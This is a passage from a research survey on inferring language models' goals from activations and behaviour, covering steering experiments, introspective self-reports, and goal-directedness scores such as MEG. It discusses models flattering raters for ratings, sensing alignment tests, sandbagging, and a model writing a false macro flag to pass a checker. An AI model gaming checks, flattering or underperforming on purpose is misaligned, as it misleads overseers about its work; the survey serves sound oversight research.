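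Devaluation resembles the test from Ward and colleagues, but that test guarantees the outcome whatever the agent does, while devaluation makes the outcome worthless, for example by leaving a rating unrecorded. If a model flatters for ratings, either change should stop the flattery. It helps to use both because each has to be stated in the prompt, where its wording could affect the model for an unrelated reason. Two quite different messages are less likely to have the same accidental effect.

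This test can still miss a disposition that involves ratings. If the assistant tends to seek high ratings whenever they are available, removing the rating will stop the flattery, just as it would if the goal came from this one prompt. Starting a new conversation would help distinguish the two because, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, it removes whatever the text had induced and leaves whatever training put into the weights. If the model seeks high ratings again in new conversations with different tasks, the tendency is more than a temporary goal.

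Swapping the persona tests whether the tendency belongs to the assistant. A researcher could have the model play a strict editor and tell it that ratings still count. If it still looks for ways to please the rater, the aim has persisted despite the change of persona. Schulz and Scheuber also suggest the reverse test, giving an unaltered copy of the model the persona without the supposed cause. If a copy told to play an eager assistant flatters just as much when it has no reason to expect a rating, the persona is enough to explain the flattery.

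When G. and Lindsey had Llama write text as one character and then read it as another, its predictions were less certain than when the characters matched. Because a persona swap also affects certainty, a change in the decoded forecast after a swap is weak evidence that the model's goal has changed.

### Rewriting "rewarded" as "penalized"

In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the apparent reward inside the model without changing the prompt. The system prompt contained the formula `reward(x)=0.2*(x%2==0)` between two tags, which gives 0.2 points for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The user asked for an odd number, but Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one.

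The decoded descriptions mentioned the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that this was a test of alignment. They also suggested that the model was still weighing odd and even answers. The reward was especially prominent at the ">" that closes the second tag, so the researchers intervened there. They changed phrases such as "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized" and turned the edit into a steering vector, as they had when they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse". They averaged this vector over five descriptions of the same token and added the result at that token only. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

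Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than the "mouse" edit, where the edited text contained the word they hoped to see. Here they replaced only the language of reward with that of penalty, yet the model switched from even numbers to odd ones. They conclude that the description captured a latent belief about the situation, upstream of the choice of number.

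Šekrst and Geld objected that a representation of the task instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, would respond in the same way as a belief. Their reason was that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized.

A simpler possibility is that the vector merely erased the information about the reward. The user had asked for an odd number, and Opus always gave one when there was no formula, so erasing that information would also have brought back odd answers. The comparison with a random vector doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to remove that particular information.

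The problem is that the user's request and the supposed penalty both favour odd numbers. A better version would ask for any number between 0 and 100, and then devalue the reward by saying that the score will be discarded. This statement would go in the user's message, after the tags. Because the model processes text from left to right, the activation at the ">" would be the same as before, and researchers could add the same vector to it. The table gives the number that each account predicts under steering, for this request and for two others that help separate the remaining accounts.

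| What the vector does | Any number, score counts | Any number, score discarded | A number that would score badly | A house number in an unrelated story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses a belief about the reward | Odd | No preference | Even | No preference |
| Acts as an instruction to answer with odd numbers | Odd | Odd | Odd | No preference |
| Creates a tendency to write odd numbers | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd |
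| Erases the reward | No preference | No preference | No preference | No preference |

"No preference" means the mix of odd and even numbers that Opus gives without a formula. Researchers would have to measure this mix first, since Opus's "random" numbers may not be evenly spread. Discarding the score is the most useful of these changes, because a belief about a reward should influence the choice only while the reward matters, whereas an instruction or an output tendency should influence it either way. Because the original behaviour was so sensitive to small details of the prompt, researchers would also need to confirm that unsteered Opus still favours even numbers when the score counts.

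Even if the first account is right, a model can have a belief about what earns points without having the goal of earning them. The unsteered model probably has that goal if it favours even numbers while the score counts, switches to odd numbers when the formula rewards them, and loses the preference when the score is discarded.

Adding manipulations doesn't help separate rival accounts that predict the same result for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations to check whether their decoder detects a model's unspoken belief that someone is testing it. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from representations of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. Decoded references to testing generally rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting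 would have moved in the same way. Researchers could distinguish such a state from a belief about being tested by using a prompt for which the two accounts predict different results, such as a benchmark question that a student has plainly copied out for help with homework.

### When talk of deception appears

Timing can sometimes substitute for a manipulation, because a plan has to exist before the steps it shapes. Automated testing had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In the rigged calculator case, it reported its own correct answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492. If it had planned to mislead the user about the tool's result, we would expect signs of the plan between the tool's reply and the answer. References to deception appeared in the decoder's output only at the answer itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out a plan.

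Their analysis of the model's internal features supports an explanation that doesn't require any aim to deceive. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When Opus wrote the answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but more strongly to the earlier result.

The absence of "deception" from the decoder's output before the answer is weaker evidence, since the NLA reads only one layer and can leave things out. The answer token is also the first point where someone reading only the transcript could notice that the reported number differs from the tool's. The decoder may likewise have produced the word "deception" because of that mismatch, since mismatches often look like deception.

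The system prompt for this session included a statement that the user couldn't see the tool's output, along with an instruction to report results accurately. Researchers could test this further by changing the first part so that the user sees the 492. A model trying to hide the tool's result should then stop or try something else, since hiding it would be pointless. A model that trusts its own arithmetic should still answer 491, perhaps with a remark about the tool.

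### Asking the model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested what a model's answer depends on when it is asked what it intended. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually answered that it was an accident.

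Next, he injected a vector representing "bread" into the model's activations at a point before the prefilled word. To get this vector, he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. With the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for thinking of it. In one case, it retracted the claim because its own reason seemed so odd.

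Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting either nothing, the matching word, or a random other word. Injecting the matching word reduced the share of replies that called the output an accident. The effect was strongest at layers slightly past the middle of the model, and Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it more than other models. Injecting the word after the prefill, while the model was reading the follow-up question, had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on what its activations had contained before the word appeared.

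The comparison with random words matters because an injection can distort answers generally. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B seemed able to detect injected concepts in yes-or-no tests, but that a general shift towards "yes" explained its success. Such a shift would have affected Lindsey's random words as well as the matching ones.

The experiment is good evidence that models can use an earlier representation when they report on their intentions, but it also clearly shows that such a report can be false. Whenever Opus accepted "bread" as its own, the word was there because Lindsey had put it there, not because the model had planned it. The report tracked only a match between the word and an earlier state. If a decoder returned "intends to say bread" from the injected activation, its output would agree with the model's own account, and both would be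 wrong about where the word came from.

The closest replication, by G. and Lindsey, shares an author with the original. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before Llama gave its verdict, they replaced the activations stored at the user's question with those from a different question. When Llama had freely chosen a food, activations from a request to describe haggis could make it report a prefill that hadn't happened. This worked at some point in the conversation for all eight topics tested. When they had prefilled an answer about haggis, the same replacement made Llama report that there had been no prefill. For the five topics where Llama reliably detected short prefills, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. It fell to below 0.01 for four of the topics and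 to 0.16 for the fifth.

The replacement worked even after Llama had finished its answer, so the comparison seems to happen only when the model reports. But the replaced activations carried information about the user's question as well as any intention formed while reading it, so Llama's report may reflect only whether its answer suited the new question. Lindsey's injection is less open to this objection because he also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence.

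Other self-reports seem to depend less on an earlier plan than on what the model would normally say. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question after prefills had led them to answer harmful requests. On average, the models said they had intended about a quarter of these answers. When they denied intending an answer, they mostly cited safety or their tendency to refuse such requests. Removing the direction associated with refusal from the models' weights nearly eliminated the difference between their reports on prefilled and natural answers. Asking whether anyone had tampered with the answer also gave quite different results from asking whether the model had intended it.

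A model's reports can also differ from its behavior. Wang and colleagues inserted a false earlier turn that gave Opus 4.5 the opposite preference. In 28% of cases, the model returned to its usual choice without identifying the turn as foreign. When they prefilled the start of its answer instead, it identified the text as foreign but went along with it, also in 28% of cases. Differences in style mainly affected whether Opus noticed the tampering, while differences in preference mainly affected whether it changed course. So a model's statement that it meant something is a poor substitute for testing whether it returns to the same choice after an interruption.

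## How goal-directedness is measured from behaviour

Checking whether a model returns to the same choice after an interruption tests for one goal in one kind of situation. A goal-directedness score combines many choices into a number for how far a system acts as if it were pursuing a named goal, and it can be computed without the system's activations. Researchers have worked out two such scores in detail. One measures how well a goal predicts what the system does, and the other measures how fully the system uses its abilities to pursue a goal.

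### A goal as a way of predicting behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

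A mouse could want cheese and be bad at getting it, so the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't predict 80% or any other success rate. MacDermott and colleagues consider every success rate the mouse could have. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its success rate. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when a policy spreads its choices evenly. They then find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse's behaviour, and compare its predictions with a blind guess.

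In symbols, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy $\pi$ with respect to a utility function $U$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi_m \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi_m(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the set of the most random policies at each level of average utility the system could reach. The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. At each decision, $s_D$ is the information the system has and $n_D$ is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the prediction and the second scores a blind guess. Both are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

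The mouse makes one decision with two options. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the most-random policies all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + e^{-\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ represents how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. At 0 it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the cheese. The best prediction for this mouse is 80%, which corresponds to $\beta = \log 2$. On average, that prediction scores

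$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50,$$

and a blind guess scores $\log\frac{1}{2} = -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is therefore $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the prediction is perfect and scores 0, so its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for goal-directed over random behaviour. With a MEG of 0.19, ten trips would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about 7 to 1. Longer tasks can provide more evidence and therefore higher scores, so a score from a single choice isn't comparable with one from a hundred-step task.

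Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the prediction if $\beta$ is chosen to fit best. Doubling them to 2 and −2 would halve the best $\beta$, and the prediction would still be 80%. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, the prediction for a mouse that always goes to the cheese would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so changing the units would make the mouse look more goal-directed.

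A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative, and $\beta = -\log 2$ predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 20% of the time. The score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the result is good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that makes the score negative for any system that does worse than random, so this mouse would score −0.19. Anyone applying MEG to intent would probably want that variant, because without it a model that reliably gives wrong answers about viruses would score as high for the goal of answering correctly as one that reliably gives right answers.

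### When nobody knows the goal

Sometimes researchers know which outcomes a system might care about but not which ones it prefers. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues compute MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest value. If the only outcome they consider is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, because the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer missing it, or be indifferent. For richer sets of outcomes, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step. This search can miss the utility function with the highest MEG, so it gives only a lower bound.

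They tested both versions on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made its moves more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored agents that played perfectly. The score for the true goal fell, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The score with a free choice of goal stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their routes better than the true goal did, and therefore scored higher.

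MEG also can't always distinguish a final goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate result, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the outcome. For example, if the macro script could affect the model's reward only through the checker's verdict, a model whose only final goal was the reward would score at least as high for the verdict as for the reward.

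### Measuring effort instead of success

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would have a low MEG for cheese however much it wanted some. Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind mostly capture ability. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r - r_0}{r_{\max} - r_0}.$$

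Here $r$ is the system's average total reward on the task, $r_0$ is the average it would earn by picking actions at random, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average that any policy with the same relevant capabilities could earn. The ratio is the system's gain over random play divided by the largest gain it could have made. A score of 1 means the system made full use of its capabilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged what the system could do.

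It is difficult to estimate what the system could have gained. Everitt and colleagues do this in Blocksworld, a simulated table of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model can reason freely, but it acts only through short commands, such as measuring a block or stacking one on another. Each measurement has a random error, typically 10% of the block's height, and the model is told that it can repeat measurements without limit.

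In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. In a separate subtask, the model only estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 rounds in which an agent makes errors like these and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is their estimate of what the model could have achieved.

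To invent an example, suppose the blocks are 10, 9, 6 and 5 cm tall. The best tower is 19 cm, and two blocks chosen at random give 15 cm on average. In the subtask, model A estimates heights so well that an agent with its errors would average 18.6 cm, but its real towers average 17.4 cm. Its score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{17.4 - 15}{18.6 - 15} \approx 0.67.$$

Model B is worse at estimating heights, and an agent with the same errors would build towers averaging 17 cm. Model B's towers also average 17 cm, so it scores 1. Model B builds shorter towers than model A but is more goal-directed, because it does as well as its abilities allow.

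Two of the other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model is given the heights and only has to name the best arrangement. The subtasks are to list arrangements, work out their heights and pick one. In the other, the model must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and 20% of the updates it receives include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything, and the model isn't given the heights.

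### Results from early 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They left out models trained to reason at length, which often made up the environment's replies. Most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers.

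The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. This ranking also differed from the ranking by performance. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Telling a model in the prompt to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap.

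A more mundane explanation is that models do worse in longer conversations. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length can't be the full explanation. But a low score still doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep answers short or finish promptly, and either aim would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

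These models are now well behind the best available. In a short post, *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), Thomas Kwa notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%, so the test has little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. Kwa thinks the method could still help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the model's score would be unexpectedly low for its abilities.

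### Newer measurements

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square and measured the share of its moves that were optimal. On average, that share fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% on maze-like ones. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

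Other grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who saw only these detours might infer that the model's goal was to collect keys, though the prompt gave it no such goal.

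They also examined whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and found that on average 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, so behaviour alone is not enough to judge goal-directedness. The 58% figure needs a baseline, because on fairly open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal, many wrong moves would be optimal on even an inaccurate map by chance. The share was 88% on the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, and 37% in the mazes.

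Other recent work measures what models tend to do without attributing a general goal to them. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts that break a stated policy, and distinguishes this tendency from the ability to take them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) scores tendencies such as answering beyond the model's knowledge, on a scale from withholding correct answers to confidently giving wrong ones. These scores are closer to measuring a disposition than a represented goal.

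### Why open-ended text is harder

Both formulas work best when a system chooses from a short list of actions.

| | MEG | Capability-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A utility function, or a set of outcomes to search over | The goal in the prompt, with a numerical reward |
| Behaviour | A policy or a record of choices, and a way to run other policies in the same environment | Many attempts at the full task and at each subtask |
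| Actions | A fixed set of options at each decision | A fixed set, so that random play has a score |
| Further requirement | A choice of which outcomes to measure | A way to calculate attainable performance from the subtasks |
| What a low score can mean | The goal predicts little, or the system is bad at pursuing it | The system held back, or was pursuing something else |

When a language model writes freely, each action is a token chosen from perhaps 100,000 options. Choosing at random produces gibberish, which pleases no user and passes no check. Compared with that baseline, almost any fluent reply would look strongly directed at almost any goal that fluent text serves, so the score would mostly reflect the ability to write English.

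The choice of outcomes is also a problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum MEG when the outcomes are its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. They therefore say that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. The outcome has to be something beyond the text, such as the user's rating or the checker's verdict.

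Researchers can get around the first problem by sorting replies into a few categories, such as praise and criticism, but the score then depends on how they sort them. If they count a polite reply that mentions one fault as criticism, a flattering model may look candid. The capability-conditioned score also needs an estimate of the best the model could have done. That estimate is calculated from a list of subtasks, and nobody has such a list for "mislead the grader".

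MEG scores also depend on the situations the system actually reaches, which is a weakness in any long interaction. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move. Similarly, one unusual opening sentence could lead a conversation to a point where the model has few chances to show its goal.

### Goals have no fixed grain

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections concern odd cases where random movement is as good as any other, such as when there is no cheese in the grid or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that all behaviour is then equally goal-directed. But the MEG formula gives 0 in both cases, because assuming the goal leads to the same predictions as a blind guess. MacDermott and colleagues treat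 a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that the goal is absent, and on that reading 0 seems right.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made more detailed by adding another condition, and the mouse's behaviour may fit both versions. With one piece of cheese on the grid, "this cheese" and "any cheese" assign the same utilities to the same moves, so the 80% mouse has a MEG of 0.19 for each. As the windy grid showed, a more detailed goal can even score higher than the true one.

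A new test can separate any two descriptions. For instance, researchers could replace the cheese with a different piece. But they have to think of the distinction first, and there is always a finer one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model used to describe it, and isn't a property of the system. They also raise the problem of finer distinctions for methods that look inside a system, including a classifier that Xu and Rivera trained on activations.

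They also object that the standard formulas assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and its best move depends on what the other expects. The calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A model trying to anticipate a grader may be in a similar position, at least if the grader also adapts to the model.

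Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the scores in suitable settings, so their conclusion is less sweeping than their title. As an interpretationist would expect, there may be nothing beyond the mouse's behaviour in further tests to settle whether it really wants this particular cheese or just any cheese. But once someone has fixed the description and the tests, how well the description predicts the mouse's behaviour is a matter of fact.

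### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function, the numbers it is trying to maximise, from its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much about the reward function remains undetermined, which depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which policies are best but usually not how it ranks the rest. More can be inferred if the agent chooses an action more often the better it is, as the mouse does in the formula for $\pi_\beta$.

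Even then, different reward functions can produce the same behaviour until the environment changes. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1.5 or open a door that leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to each room, and another assigns 2 to the red room and 0 to the blue room. The door is worth 1 on average under both, so the agent behaves the same way with either. If the door now leads to the red room 90% of the time, it is still worth 1 under the first reward function but 1.8 under the second. An agent with the first reward function will still mostly take the sure reward, while one with the second will now prefer the door.

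Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same and the researchers are right about how the agent chooses, because all the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour then rank policies in the same order. The guarantee fails if the environment's dynamics change at all, or if the agent starts to weigh later rewards differently against earlier ones. Reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can then differ as much as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

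The assumption about how the agent chooses is also a weak point. A mouse that avoids cheese 80% of the time could be competently avoiding something it dislikes or making systematic errors in pursuing something it likes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Skalse and Abate, show that inferring both an agent's goal and its way of choosing from the same behaviour always admits degenerate answers, even with a preference for simple explanations.

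Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict behaviour either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that observers know what an agent is trying to maximise but not its world model, its picture of what causes what. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. Two world models fit all the observations of these treatments. If another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, A helps 20% of patients and B helps 80% under the first model. Under the second, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. Although the AI's goal hasn't changed, its past behaviour doesn't show which treatment it will choose.

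Bellot and colleagues also show when prediction is possible. Observers can sometimes rule out a decision, particularly if the new situation was already common in the data. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities further. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, observers cannot rule out any decision from its past behaviour. If the agent has learned a substitute goal, useful predictions require an assumption about how closely that goal tracks the intended one.

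They define an AI as intending to be fair if, according to its own world model, changing a person's group would not change the expected outcome of its decision. They prove that behaviour can never show that an AI fails this condition or comes close to meeting it. Under this definition, behaviour therefore could not provide the ground truth for a decoded statement such as "intends to treat applicants equally".

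### Scores relative to a declared set of goals

One reply is to ask which of several stated goals best fits the behaviour, rather than look for a single correct goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends goal-directedness measures on these grounds. The measures make the interpretation explicit by naming the candidate goals, and they show that the behaviour is close to what some goal would produce, not that this goal is the agent's own.

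In an invented example, researchers tell a model whether the checker reads or ignores the macro flag, with each condition used half the time. Model A writes the flag in 90% of cases when the checker reads it and 10% when the checker ignores it. Model B writes it in 90% of cases under both conditions. The declared goals are "pass the check", which makes writing the flag worthwhile only if the checker reads it, and "declare compliance", which makes it worthwhile either way.

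| | MEG for "pass the check" | MEG for "declare compliance" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.18 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Testing only "pass the check" would not distinguish the models. They have the same score for that goal because it predicts the flag equally well for both models when the checker reads the flag, and makes no prediction when the checker ignores it. Comparing the scores for both goals shows that "pass the check" describes model A better, while "declare compliance" describes model B better. Neither score would reveal a goal that nobody had listed, such as saving effort by omitting useless lines.

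For open-ended text, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, declare a whole family of goals and report how uncertain they are about which member is right. They treat each complete reply $o$ as a single action, which avoids scoring it token by token. A fixed language model converts the reply into a list of numbers $\phi(o)$, and every candidate reward is a weighted sum of these, $R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top\phi(o)$. The data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with $o^+$ from a model that had undergone training to be less toxic and $o^-$ from the model before that training. The probability that a candidate reward prefers the first is

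$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(R_\theta(o^+) - R_\theta(o^-))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant. Bou and colleagues start with no preference among the weights $\theta$ and update their probabilities with each batch of pairs. If the range of plausible weights narrows, the data are reducing the ambiguity. If it widens, the evidence may conflict or the family of rewards may be wrong. They then trained the original model on the average inferred reward, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true one.

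*Learning from Failures* (2025) gives more weight to failures and reports that this leaves fewer reward functions that fit.

Both approaches narrow the range of possible rewards only within the declared family. If a model's aim isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, a reward that only resembles it can still receive a high probability. Bou and colleagues also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so the inferred reward describes what the extra training changed and leaves out any goal that both versions share.

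Testing a model in new situations, such as one where the checker stops reading the flag, can eliminate some of the goals that would explain its behaviour, but will usually leave more than one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* cites a 2016 proof by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design the environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. However, the proof assumes that the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, which language models are unlikely to do.

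## Using goal-directedness scores as labels for a decoder

Goal-directedness scores could supply known goals for testing a decoder without anyone planting them. But scores and decoders describe different things. A score is a number calculated from a named goal and a model's choices over many episodes, whereas a decoder turns activations from one moment into words.

Suppose a model usually writes the false macro flag when a checker reads it and rarely writes it when the checker ignores it. The model would have a positive score for "pass the check", and researchers could attach that label to every script it writes in this setting. The label would show how strongly passing the check governs the flag overall, but not whether the model represented the check at any particular token. The model would also sometimes write the flag when the checker ignores it. The label might be wrong for those scripts,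 so even a perfect decoder would sometimes disagree with it.

A score also can't show which wording of a description is correct. "Trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "line that satisfies the checker" predict the same choices, so they would receive the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its goal might be labelled "cheese" because of its behaviour, and a decoder that correctly described its inner state as "something yellow" would be marked wrong. They also cite research on real mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task rather than the goal itself. If a language model works like that, it could have a high score for a goal that its activations don't represent.

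A score can label which of several named goals best predicts a model's behaviour in a given context, and how strongly. MacDermott and colleagues propose including the network's internals in the score by searching over utility functions that take its hidden states as input. They leave this for future work, and it would still produce a number rather than a sentence.

### Classifying policies as goal-directed

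Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness without identifying the goal. They compared three ways of generating a policy. The first picks an action at random in every state. The second assigns a random reward to every step the agent could take and finds a nearly optimal policy for those rewards. The third does the same but gives a meaningful reward to only a few steps, so a good policy has to look further ahead.

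The score of a policy $\pi$ compares how likely two of these methods are to produce it. With random rewards and random actions, it is

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

Computing this directly would mean going through every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to estimate the probability $c$ that a policy came from random rewards. By Bayes' rule,

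$$G(\pi) = \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A policy that the classifier rates at 0.8 has a score of 4, because it is four times as likely to come from optimising a random reward as from random actions. The same formula can compare sparse rewards with dense ones.

The test used small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions. Optimal policies tended to stay in one place less often and to reach states with more possible next states. A simple classifier could use these features to distinguish optimal policies from random ones, but the features weren't enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense rewards.

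In Taxi, a game about delivering a passenger, a more complex classifier did learn to separate sparse from dense rewards. To check what it had learned, Xu and Rivera took trained taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the policies' goal-directedness ratings, but the ratings hardly changed. The classifier may have been measuring something simpler, such as how often a policy stays where it is. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive.

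Finally, they fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems. They graded the model's prediction of every token in dense training, but of only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text in sparse training. They then trained a classifier on these models' activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It ranked the one-token models as the most sparse, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense ones. It also classed a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

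This is a weak basis for labelling goals. The graded tokens were random, so on average the sparse training has the same objective as the dense training, with noisier updates. The classifier could have learned to detect that noise. Xu and Rivera warn that it may be picking up quirks of fine-tuning. They also point out that labelling a model by how it was trained assumes that such training makes a model goal-directed, which is the hypothesis they wanted to test. The label doesn't specify a goal, so a decoder couldn't learn from it to distinguish passing a check from saving effort.

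Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can work at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They argue that very different networks can achieve the same goal, so there is no common pattern to find. This is an obstacle to reading goals from the weights of separately trained networks, but less of one for a decoder that reads activations from one model, or from several versions of it that still share most of their representations.

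### Decoding maps and plans in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines a behavioural score with decoding of beliefs and plans, but it keeps the goal fixed. To reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's representation of the grid, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict what was on a square from an activation and the square's coordinates. The network was right for about 70% of squares, and for 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39%. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

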